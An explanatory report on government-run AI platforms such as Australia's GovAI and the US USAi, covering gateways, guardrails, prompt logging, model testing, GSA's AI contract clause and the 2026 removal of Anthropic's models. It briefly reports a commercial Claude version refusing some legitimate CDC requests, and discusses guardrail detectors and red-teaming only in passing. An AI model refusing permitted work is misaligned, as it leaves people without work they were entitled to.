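# State-run national AI platforms: safety control and surveillance risk

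## How a state-run AI platform works and what power it gives

A state-run AI platform is a service that a government or its contractor runs to give many users shared access to AI models, data for those models, or both. The users can be civil servants, researchers, companies or the public. A single body, the operator, chooses vendors, negotiates terms and checks security for everyone, which each ministry that wants a chatbot would otherwise have to do itself. The operator also runs the platform day to day and holds its administrative rights, which puts it between every user and every model.

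Governments want these platforms for different reasons. Australia's Department of Finance runs GovAI, launched in July 2025 (Johnson, 2025), where public servants can learn about AI models and use them for office work. The United Arab Emirates has announced FedAI, on which government bodies will build and run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), as part of a strategy to move half of government sectors, services and operations to such agents within two years, according to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026). Pakistan's federal government plans a ChatGPT-like system to monitor ministries, employee productivity and compliance with government directives, according to Pakistan Today's *Govt to Launch ChatGPT-like AI to Monitor Ministries* (2026). All three could run on much the same software, because an assistant for drafting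 memos and a tool for monitoring staff both need a model, a store of official data and a record of who did what.

### The layers of a platform

The bottom layer is computing power, meaning the data centres and specialised chips that models run on. A government can own these or rent them. Australia's learning apps for public servants run on a collaboration service called GovTEAMS, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to the conditions of use on the GovAI website.

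The next layer is data, meaning the documents, statistics and records that a model can draw on when it answers, or that developers can use to train new models. Some platforms offer little besides data. Data consolidation, in which an operator joins records from separate agencies so that officials can search or analyse them together, raises questions about surveillance even before a model uses the records.

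The next layer is the hosted models, which the operator may run on machines it controls or reach by passing requests to a company's servers. Public servants who use GovAI Chat, the platform's chat application, can choose among models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Mistral, according to the GovAI blog. Every request to one of these models goes through the gateway, a layer of software that can check, change, count or stop it. The top layer is the applications, such as a chat window, a document summariser or an agency's own software.

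*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in the United States, divides AI into four layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, models (with their data) and applications. It doesn't treat the gateway as a separate layer, which makes sense for a survey that covers who builds AI capacity and who profits from it. For safety and surveillance, though, the gateway matters more than anything around it, because it is the one point where a single piece of software handles every prompt along with the sender's identity.

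### Who builds the layers

Sitaraman and Parek sort government efforts into four approaches. In outsourced provision, a government obtains AI from private firms. Their example is the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, for which Amazon's cloud division provided computing power while OpenAI and Anthropic donated toolkits and access to models. Outsourcing is the quickest way to get a service running, but it leaves the government dependent on a few firms and, over time, less able to understand what it is buying.

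In networked collaboration, universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations receive public money and make most of the technical decisions themselves. New York's Empire AI, which has its computing centre at the university in Buffalo, is one example. Such networks can take on research that no company would fund, but they need large, lasting budgets to compete with industry for staff.

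State-corporate fusion occurs where the state has a large presence in the private sector through investment funds and state-owned companies. Sitaraman and Parek put China and the UAE in this category. Members of the Emirati royal families invest in AI projects and also head government agencies, so outsiders have trouble telling public benefit from private gain.

In the last approach, public options, the government creates and runs its own AI resources alongside those available on the market. One example is Japan's ABCI computing system, which both public researchers and companies can use.

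Countries mix these approaches. The survey also lists the UAE under public options because of its Falcon language model. It does not cover Australia, whose GovAI platform looks like a hybrid. The Department of Finance runs the platform, and private firms supply the cloud and the models.

Supporters of public provision argue that public projects can serve needs that profit-seeking firms neglect and add some competition to a market dominated by a handful of companies. They also argue that officials who have built AI systems know better how to buy and regulate them, and that a country with its own capacity depends less on foreign suppliers. Sitaraman and Parek acknowledge that the main drawback of public options is the significant and sustained investment they require, in staff as well as technology. This is a serious problem for a shared platform, because if funding runs out after the launch,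 the models become outdated and users return to commercial tools, but the operator still holds the records of everyone who ever logged in.

The survey compares the approaches on state capacity, dependence on private firms, market competition, national security and economic inequality. The choice of approach has little effect on what the operator learns about its users, because a platform made entirely of rented parts can log prompts as thoroughly as one the state built from scratch.

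### One request, from login to the administrator's screen

An Australian public servant must log in before using GovAI Chat, for example to summarise a consultation paper. According to the GovAI website, access has run through GovTEAMS, which confirms the user's identity before the application opens. The Department of Finance forbids group mailboxes for GovAI's learning apps because all use must be "traceable to a single user for auditing purposes". The British government's chatbot for the general public similarly uses a code to group a signed-in person's interactions into a conversation history, and the government stores a record of the conversations, according to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*.

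She picks a model, uploads the paper and types her request. The application sends all this to the gateway with her identifier. The gateway checks that her account is active, that she may use that model and that she has quota left. GovAI Chat caps tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, so a very long document could use up much of a user's quota.

Next, the request goes through a guardrail, a filter that checks requests or answers while a model is in use and blocks or flags some of them. A simple guardrail searches for fixed patterns, such as the format of a tax number. A more elaborate one runs a small model that scores the text for risks such as attempted hacking. On a shared platform, the operator decides which score is too high and what happens to text that exceeds it.

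If the request passes, the software usually adds text that she didn't type, which can include standing instructions from the operator ("answer in plain English, do not give legal advice") and passages from relevant documents. GovAI Chat can draw on a list of trusted websites, including .gov.au domains. The model receives the request and the added text together and generates a summary, which may go through another guardrail before she sees it. The Department of Finance promises that GovAI Chat does not use prompts or uploaded files to train models.

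The gateway also keeps an interaction log, which can hold the user's prompt, the answer, any uploaded file and the user's details. The software automatically collects telemetry as well, which covers only counts, times, costs and categories of task. An operator can keep the telemetry and discard the text. This protects users a good deal, but timestamps can still show that one employee sent forty requests on the night before a document leaked.

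Administrators can monitor use of the platform through a dashboard. USAi, the American counterpart of GovAI, has a Console that shows real-time metrics on how agencies use its models. A fuller dashboard might also list guardrail alerts and let administrators open the flagged prompts. How much an administrator can see depends on access rights, and users rarely learn what those are. The GovAI website tells staff that their activity falls under "standard government audit and access logging requirements" and advises them to treat the service like any other government computer system. The site gives no retention period and names no office that may read the prompts, although agency security chiefs can request the security documentation.

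### Four powers

Her request succeeded only because the operator had made the model available, allowed the request in its settings and kept her account open. The operator also had a record of the exchange. These facts reflect the operator's four powers: to admit models, configure the service, record its use and withdraw access. Each power can make a platform safer, but can also help an operator who wants to control people.

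The operator first decides which models to admit, and can require a model to pass an evaluation before it appears on the platform. A central team can check once for security holes or dangerous answers on behalf of small agencies that have no specialists. In Australia, a security official at the Department of Finance must authorise any GovAI Chat trial before it begins. GovAI has added models from Google and Nvidia, according to iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Tools*, part of the government's AI plan, notes that agencies can use the models on the platform without negotiating separate contracts.

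The drawback of this convenience is that one body decides who may use which models. It could reject a model because the developer had displeased a minister. Outsiders could not tell this from a rejection on safety grounds unless the operator published its tests and their results.

Configuring the platform is a less visible power, because users see the answers but never the settings behind them. If researchers discover a phrase that makes a model reveal confidential files, one new rule at the gateway protects every agency the same afternoon. The operator could use the same kind of rule to block questions about a corruption inquiry, or write a standing instruction that makes summaries of government policy slightly more favourable than the facts warrant. Even a sensible setting can introduce bias. A list of trusted websites that favours government domains should reduce errors, but it will also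 favour the government's account of its own work.

Recording prompts lets a government check how its staff use AI, a benefit that critics of surveillance sometimes understate. In 2023 it emerged that staff at Australia's Department of Home Affairs had experimented with ChatGPT. The department had kept no formal register of their prompts and relied on a questionnaire that staff answered from memory. iTnews' *Home Affairs downplays staff code experiments with ChatGPT* reports that Senator David Shoebridge criticised this method. The department maintained that there was no evidence that anyone had entered classified information, but a log would have let it check the prompts themselves.

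But a log that helps an auditor trace a leak also helps a manager find out who has been asking about whistleblower protection. The usual safeguard is purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use data only for the purpose for which it collected them. The Department of Finance promises not to use personal information from its learning apps for another purpose without consent "unless required or authorised by law". The protection therefore depends on what the law authorises, which a later parliament can change. In Pakistan's case the rule would protect staff even less, because if officials collect the data to monitor employees, monitoring is the permitted purpose.

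If the operator finds a serious flaw in a model, it can withdraw the model from all users at once, whereas under separate contracts each ministry would have to notice the problem and act on it. The operator can cut off a vendor, an agency or a single inconvenient employee just as quickly. A company that hosts the platform's services may also have this power. For example, users of GovAI's learning apps must also follow Microsoft's acceptable use policy because Microsoft hosts the underlying service, and a host can enforce its own terms.

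Withdrawing AI agents is more serious than withdrawing a chatbot, whose users can still write their own memos. In a speech reproduced in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, described a government that uses agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that the first federal agents started work in May and included ones for procurement and tax auditing. It also reports that at least 90% of agentic systems are to run inside secure government infrastructure, where an "Agent Control Tower" would oversee them, with continuous audits by AI systems and human reviewers. If FedAI turns out this way, whoever controls the tower could stop a malfunctioning tax agent within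 minutes, but could also stop a tax audit.

### Reading the flags: an illustrative example

An operator that records prompts still has to find the harmful ones. Officials can't read a million messages, so a detector flags the suspicious ones for them to review. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose users send 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are misuse, and the detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It flags 90 harmful prompts, misses 10, and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The officials therefore receive 10,089 flagged prompts, of which about 0.9% are misuse, and they read about 111 harmless prompts for each harmful one.

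A formula shows where the trouble lies. Let p be the share of all prompts that are misuse, s the share of misuse that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Here p is 0.0001, s is 0.9 and f is 0.01. Catching all misuse (s = 1) would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.9% to 1%. That share depends mostly on the false alarm rate, f. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless prompts, or about one in 11,000.

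The detector is still useful for safety. Officials who read 10,089 prompts at random would expect to find one case of misuse, but they find 90 when they read the 10,089 that the detector flags. At two minutes a prompt, this takes about 336 hours, which a small team can manage. The burden falls on the people who wrote the 9,999 harmless prompts. An official has read those prompts and, on a platform where every account belongs to one identifiable person, may know who wrote them.

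An operator can reduce this burden by hiding names until a reviewer confirms misuse. It can also run a second detector over the flagged prompts. If the second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, 81 harmful prompts and about 100 harmless ones would remain. The real gain would be smaller, because two detectors that read the same text tend to make mistakes on the same sentences. Alternatively, the operator can have the guardrail block flagged prompts automatically without showing them to any official. Nobody would lose privacy, but 9,999 legitimate requests would fail.

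The results also depend on how the operator defines misuse. If the operator widens the definition to include private use of an office tool, so that one prompt in a hundred qualifies, the same detector flags 9,000 prompts correctly and 9,900 wrongly. The share of flags that are correct rises to 48%, which would look like an improvement to an oversight committee, but officials read nearly twice as many prompts as before.

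### Where enforcement stops

These controls apply only to requests that pass through the gateway. A public servant can still open a commercial chatbot on a phone, and anyone with a decent computer can download an open model and run it without an operator.

Much of the AI use outside the platform is official. Australia's Department of Social Services lists GovAI, two versions of Microsoft Copilot and the transcription service Otter AI in its public statement on AI, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. The Attorney-General's Department chose Copilot Chat and Google's NotebookLM, and one of its officials told reporters that the department's guardrails were policy-based, not technical, according to iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*. Those guardrails work only as far as staff follow them. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping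 Rules* reports that even at the Department of Finance, which operates GovAI, the classification of the data determines which AI tool an employee may use. GovAI Chat is still a trial. Its second phase began on 27 July 2026 and, according to the GovAI website, is open only to staff on government devices whose agencies have agreed to take part, and only for public information and material with the routine marking OFFICIAL.

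A clean log is limited evidence that nobody is misusing AI. People who intend to misuse a model have the best reason to avoid a service that knows their names, so the log will mostly record conscientious users. Strict settings could make this worse if they block so many ordinary requests that impatient staff switch to tools nobody checks.

A government can extend its reach by routing more work through the gateway. It can block outside chatbots on office networks, make the platform compulsory for certain tasks, or write it into law, as Kazakhstan has done. Each step exposes more misuse to the guardrails, but it also records more innocent people in the log and leaves fewer alternatives when the gateway breaks. A compulsory gateway with no substitute is a single point of failure, so if it fails, all the work that depends on it stops.

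## The US platform USAi and how it tests and logs models

US federal agencies can choose whether to use USAi. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys buildings, goods and technology for the rest of the government, launched the platform in August 2025 so that agencies could try AI models before paying for any. GSA described it at the time as an evaluation suite with a chat assistant, a code generator and a document summariser, free for every agency. USAi grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA had given its own staff in March 2025. By September 2025, USAi offered models from OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025).

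Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026) reports that Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said agencies can also succeed with tools outside USAi and that GSA would be content if a better service came along. An agency that dislikes USAi's rules or logging can therefore leave, which limits the platform's power. Individual employees have less choice, since their agency decides which tools they may use.

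### From free trial to paid service

In 2025, Whitman did not expect agencies to use USAi long term, because he thought the market might take over. The platform has since become more permanent. In June 2026, GSA deputy administrator Michael Lynch told a conference that more than 25 agencies were using it and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year (MeriTalk, 2026).

Lynch gave that target while the platform was still free. Around the start of September, GSA changed its website to list a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to Will's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026). Agencies now pay for the platform and reimburse GSA for the cost of their model use. GSA did not answer Will's questions about the amounts. Agencies had also been buying ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude directly at a discount under a GSA programme called OneGov.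 Those deals were due to expire at the end of September, although some suppliers had agreed to extend theirs.

At a webinar in October, Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, made the case for agencies paying for USAi. Bracken's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) reports that GSA does the "boring work" of buying, security approval and testing, which can take a single agency months. Palmer also described a move from small pilots to broader "operational use".

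The price gives agencies a reason to look at which employees use the models most. It also changes GSA's position as a tester, because agencies' fees now pay for the platform and GSA could lose some of those agencies if it withdrew a popular model.

### How GSA tests models

GSA runs three evaluations before it offers a model, according to FedScoop. One tests safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech. Another measures how well the model answers questions. The third is red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to see how well it resists. A safety team that works only on USAi reviews the results, and agencies can give their views.

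Agencies then compare the models head-to-head in their own work. An employee gives two models the same task and judges which answer is better. This tests what the agency needs, which a general exam can't do, but a small trial can easily mislead. If employees prefer model A in 55 of 100 comparisons, the result could easily be chance, because the standard error would be five percentage points if the models were equally good. The agency would need about 400 comparisons to distinguish a gap of that size clearly from chance. Employees also choose the tasks themselves, so the preferred model may be better only for those who like testing chatbots.

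GSA also scores the models itself. David Shive, its chief information officer, told FedScoop that USAi shows users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. The tests run while employees are using the models, and they combine controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with commercial tools. Shive said that they "look like filters but they're not", which suggests that they measure answers without blocking them. This kind of testing requires a record of what employees do. Shive said the telemetry captures user behaviour as well as model behaviour, so the data used to detect bias also contain information about the employees.

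Agencies get bias scores as information, and the scores don't exclude any model. Shive insisted that each agency must decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. FedScoop's description of the three earlier evaluations gives no pass mark either, so it is unclear how badly a model would have to do before GSA rejected it.

In March 2026 GSA announced that it would work with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates advanced AI models for the government. CAISI agreed to supply testing tools and advice on method, and to help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and run hands-on tests in real federal work. The choice of benchmarks matters because a model that scores very well in mathematics can still leave an important date out of a summary. GSA and CAISI also promised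 guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The announcement gives CAISI no power to approve or reject a model, so that decision stays with GSA.

GSA has published much more about its methods than about its results. Its launch and partnership announcements, and its officials' interviews with FedScoop and Nextgov/FCW, include no test scores and no example of a model that GSA refused because of a test. FedScoop reported in September 2025 that GSA was still reviewing Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that had given antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers earlier that year, but that review was for a purchasing deal, not for admission to USAi. GSA removed Anthropic's models in 2026 because of a dispute between the company and the administration, not because of a failed evaluation.

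Whitman told Nextgov/FCW in February 2026 that "we owe the public some transparency" and that GSA would release a report on the platform's first six months. He was talking mainly about how agencies use AI and whether USAi works. A report on those subjects could omit safety scores, and outsiders still could not check whether the tests affect which models GSA offers.

### The contract clause

An evaluation before admission covers only the version of a model that was tested, and suppliers often update their models, sometimes without changing the name. GSA addressed this problem with contract clause 552.239-7001 in its purchasing regulation. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from the regulation that GSA can apply before it completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and can add it to existing contracts, according to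 Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

The clause covers far more than USAi. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it applies when the government buys a large language model (LLM), a chatbot, an AI agent or an office tool in which an LLM is a material feature, provided that government data go into the model or come out of it. GSA planned to add the clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of standing contracts. The clause binds the suppliers behind USAi only if GSA has written it into their USAi contracts.

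Under the clause, the government may run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), a blog post for technology buyers, the government can test the product as its employees use it, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools. Testing the live product can catch problems that would not appear in a demonstration version, such as a faulty filter or a badly written standing instruction. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a company could not stop a test by citing standard terms that forbid benchmarking.

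The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes answers more biased, weakens guardrails or other limits on behaviour, or reduces performance or truthfulness. The notice has to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the evaluation found. Zava points out that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice can arrive after the change has taken effect. For example, if a contractor updates its model on 1 March and discovers on 20 March that the update made it easier to get dangerous instructions from the model, the notice is due on 27 March, when agencies will have been using the updated model for almost four weeks. A contractor that seldom tests its models will also find few changes to report, which is a good reason for the government to run its own assessments.

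If a contractor wants to replace a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days for a major version change, or 15 days for a minor one. This gives an agency time to repeat its tests. For AI agents, the contractor must provide a summary of the intermediate steps, the sources the agent consulted and any access by human reviewers, as far as the system records them. An auditor could use this summary to see that an agent opened the wrong file, though GSA concedes in the clause that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

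The government can also suspend use of a model "at any time". In the June draft, it could suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The broader wording helps when officials suspect a serious flaw but can't yet prove it, because they can stop the model before they investigate. But it also lets them suspend a model that has no performance problem, and a supplier has weaker grounds for appeal if it believes the real reason was political.

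### What industry objected to and what GSA changed

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March 2026 and required contracting officers to put the clause into all contracts for AI capabilities. After strong reactions from contractors, GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The revised draft, issued on 17 June, covered only large language models and made an exception where the LLM was incidental to the main purpose of the purchase. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, called this exception important but hard to apply because the draft did not define its boundary clearly.

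More than 75 comments on the June draft arrived by the August deadline. The main complaint was that the clause gave companies duties they could not carry out. Palantir, whose data-analysis platform can run other developers' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It called holding a platform provider responsible for models outside its control "fundamentally flawed and irrational," according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Nvidia made a similar complaint about developers of open-weight models, who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and may never see government data or deal with the government. If the clause imposed duties on these developers, they could not comply, and the government would lose access to their models.

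The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argued that contractors in such roles cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to disclose intermediate steps. Another trade association, the Professional Services Council (PSC), welcomed some of the June revisions, including a narrower licence for the government and stronger protection of contractors' intellectual property. PSC (2026) still asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens.

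The companies' point about control is reasonable, and it also applies to GSA, which offers models on USAi that other organisations trained and that it can't fully inspect. The clause deals with this by making the company that signs the contract responsible and leaving it to obtain what it needs from its own suppliers. This works well enough when the contractor has bargaining power over the developer, but a small reseller of a very large company's model has little.

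GSA addressed part of the complaint in the final text. The June draft had separate sets of duties for developers, operators and other roles. The final clause extends duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to Nvidia's proposal that "obligations should follow the data". Contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to the makers of fully open models, meaning those released with their code and training data as well as their weights. This exception doesn't cover models released with only their weights, so Nvidia got only part of what it asked for. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order's value.

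Another dispute was about political neutrality. The June draft required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a July 2025 executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". GSA removed most of this language. Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah", according to Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

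Civil liberties groups were more cautious. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but said nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worried that officials could label a view ideological and then refuse to work with a company whose model expressed it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text reduced the room for political pressure on suppliers but still left some. Their concern is stronger because the government chooses the tests and can suspend a model at any time.

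### What the platform records

The clause also protects information about how the government uses AI. It defines "government usage context" as records created by the government's use of a model that reveal how the government works or what its nonpublic priorities are. For example, an agency's questions to a model, even without the answers, could show which company it was about to investigate. The definition restricts what suppliers can do with such records, but not what agencies can do with records about their own staff. The relevant documents for staff records are the platform's privacy policy and the assessments agencies carry out before handling personal data.

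GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* covers every agency on the platform. USAi collects users' names, email addresses, organisations and login times. It also collects their prompts, the answers, the documents they upload, any ratings or comments they leave, and the web searches that the chat tool generates from their prompts. It records their internet address, location, browser and operating system, as well as where they navigate and what they click.

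Each agency's administrators can read that agency's logs. According to the policy, GSA does not manage those data, and Shive told FedScoop that GSA had deliberately separated the agencies' telemetry so that it could not see another agency's users. Whitman has said that GSA works with information about which agencies adopt the tools, for what purposes, how many people use them and with what effect. But GSA still runs the platform's machines, and its agreement with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, makes GSA responsible for deleting FHFA's raw logs. The separation therefore depends on access rules that GSA maintains.

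Two assessments show how the rules work in individual agencies. FHFA assessed its own staff's use in March (*Privacy Impact Assessment*, 2026), and GSA did the same in June (GSA, 2026).

| | GSA's own staff | FHFA's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the records | Support staff, for particular incidents; security staff, for audit logs; platform administrators, for running the service | FHFA staff in any office who need to know; GSA staff, for running the service |
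| How long raw records last | 30 days for prompts and answers | Until 30 days after the agreement with GSA ends, or July 2026 at the latest |
| Permitted uses | Security, support, administration and product improvement | Evaluating the models and monitoring for appropriate use |

GSA also keeps redacted copies of its staff's prompts and answers for analysis and product improvement, and does not give a fixed retention period. How well redaction protects staff depends on what is removed. Removing a name from a prompt does little to hide the person's identity if the text describes a project that only three people work on.

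The documents disagree on whether model suppliers can see prompts. According to the privacy policy, vendors have no access to prompts, answers or uploaded documents, and FHFA repeats this in its assessment. But GSA's assessment of its own use lists "AI Service Providers" among the recipients of prompts and answers, for processing by the model, under contracts that forbid training on government data. Both statements could be true if "providers" means the cloud companies that host the models and "vendors" means the companies that developed them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do both, so the distinction would mean little for them. GSA could resolve this by naming the recipients.

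### Monitoring staff and auditing their work

Federal agencies have good reasons to log their employees' use of AI. Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, may need to know whether an official copied a confidential file into a chatbot or let a model make a decision that the law reserves for a person. Agencies must also keep records of official business. The privacy policy permits using logs for audits, oversight by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (the audit office of Congress), and compliance with records law.

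But it also permits agencies to use the logs "for their own purposes, including but not limited to" these, which hardly limits their use. Whether a manager may search the logs for whistleblowers therefore depends on each agency's own rules. FHFA's assessment offers its staff little reassurance, since they see a notice at login that the agency may monitor their activity and that they have no expectation of privacy.

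USAi's logging is mandatory, and GSA's administrators can produce reports on an individual's logins, volume and frequency of use, feedback and costs, as well as troubleshooting logs for a particular person. GSA also runs automatic alerts for unusual activity, and, as with any search for rare misuse, most of the people flagged may have done nothing wrong. GSA states that the system "is not deployed as an employee surveillance tool", but this depends on the promise to use the reports only for security, support and administration. Administration is a broad category that could include a manager checking why one analyst uses the tool far more than the rest of the team.

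The Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to publish a notice about any system from which it retrieves records by a person's name or another identifier. GSA concluded that USAi needs no such notice because the agency does not regularly retrieve personal information in this way. Employees also have no procedure for correcting records about themselves, since GSA's position is that the system keeps no records about individuals. That position is hard to reconcile with the individual reports. The reports may be rare enough for GSA to be right about the law, but an employee who is the subject of one would still have no procedure for correcting it.

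Audits are a stronger argument for long retention of prompts than the duty to keep records. FHFA exports finished work, such as memos and summaries, to its own network and keeps it there under the normal schedule for that type of document. An agency that does this can meet much of its record-keeping duty without storing every prompt. But if an inspector general opens an inquiry at GSA two months after an incident, the raw prompts will be gone, and the redacted version may not be enough to establish who did what.

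Thirty days seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary use, if an agency can preserve particular logs once an investigation has begun. GSA's other rules also help, since support staff see prompts only when an incident requires it and the system monitors administrators too. The general privacy policy would be better if it set these conditions for every agency. It currently refers to a "limited period" without stating the length, and lets each agency choose its purposes.

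USAi's logs are mostly about government employees, and its design keeps each agency's records separate. A March 2025 executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, aims to do the opposite with the government's much larger stores of data about the public. It directs agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified agency records, to the maximum extent consistent with law, and to allow agencies to share and consolidate those records. It also seeks federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order affects many more people than USAi's logs do, and people applying for benefits have far less choice about handing over information than employees typing prompts. USAi's prompts and uploaded files can also contain the public's records. FHFA, for example, planned to upload case files on people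 suspected of misconduct in mortgage transactions, so that a model could summarise them and help draft suspension orders. The order's wording is broad enough that officials might claim access to these prompts and files as well.

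## The removal of Anthropic's models from USAi in 2026

On 27 February 2026, GSA withdrew Anthropic's models from USAi for every agency. It reversed the decision five weeks later, after a federal judge blocked the presidential order that prompted it.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks between Anthropic and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) about offering Claude models on the department's own platform, GenAI.mil. The department insisted on a contract term that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling in the lawsuit that followed.

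Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a policy that by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining limits but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI systems use deadly force on their own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated.

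The government argued that the law limits what the military may do and that a supplier may not add its own limits. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, accused the company of seeking an "operational veto". By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei assured the department before the ban that the company had no objection. Government lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem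 Anthropic had worked with the government to fix.

The government had good reason to buy from another supplier, because a commander can't wait for a company to respond, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other suppliers to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The dispute went to court because the government did much more than change suppliers.

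On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the lawsuit, later noted that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

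### Who cut off what

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

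The same day, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from both USAi, where agencies could already use its models, and the Multiple Award Schedule, a route for new purchases. Removing Anthropic from the schedule went beyond the president's order, because state and local governments can also buy from the schedule.

Other agencies acted on their own systems and contracts, independently of USAi. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal human resources, blocked access to Claude that day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. Department of Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall blocks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The Treasury had no Anthropic models left in its systems by the end of the following week.

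Anthropic sued on 9 March in the federal district court in San Francisco. On 26 March Judge Lin barred the agencies from carrying out the president's and Hegseth's orders while the case continued. She delayed her injunction for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court for an emergency stay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. On 3 April GSA withdrew its February announcement and said it was restoring the previous situation. It promised Anthropic models in GSA Chat, on the purchasing schedule and in "external facing services". That phrase presumably covers USAi, which GSA did not name.

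### Whether the platform made the removal faster or wider

USAi made the removal faster, but only by a few days. GSA could drop the models for all of the platform's users at once, while agencies with their own accounts and contracts took between a few hours and about a week.

Agencies that used Claude only through USAi had no say in its removal and could not delay it while their lawyers studied the president's order. Outside USAi, agencies followed the order unevenly. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence of any action by the Social Security Administration or the Federal Reserve Board, though they may have had little to remove. Judge Lin found that the Department of Veterans Affairs, NASA and three other agencies had taken steps to comply, but that the evidence did not show a final decision.

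USAi did not widen the removal, because the president's order already covered every agency. It could do so only if GSA removed a model without such an order.

Central removal also has the advantage of being easier to challenge. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that the agencies had issued orders the law did not authorise, and Lin had to examine the evidence for each agency separately. The claim against GSA succeeded because GSA had publicly announced a definite decision, while the claims against the five agencies with incomplete evidence failed. GSA could also reverse its own removals with one announcement.

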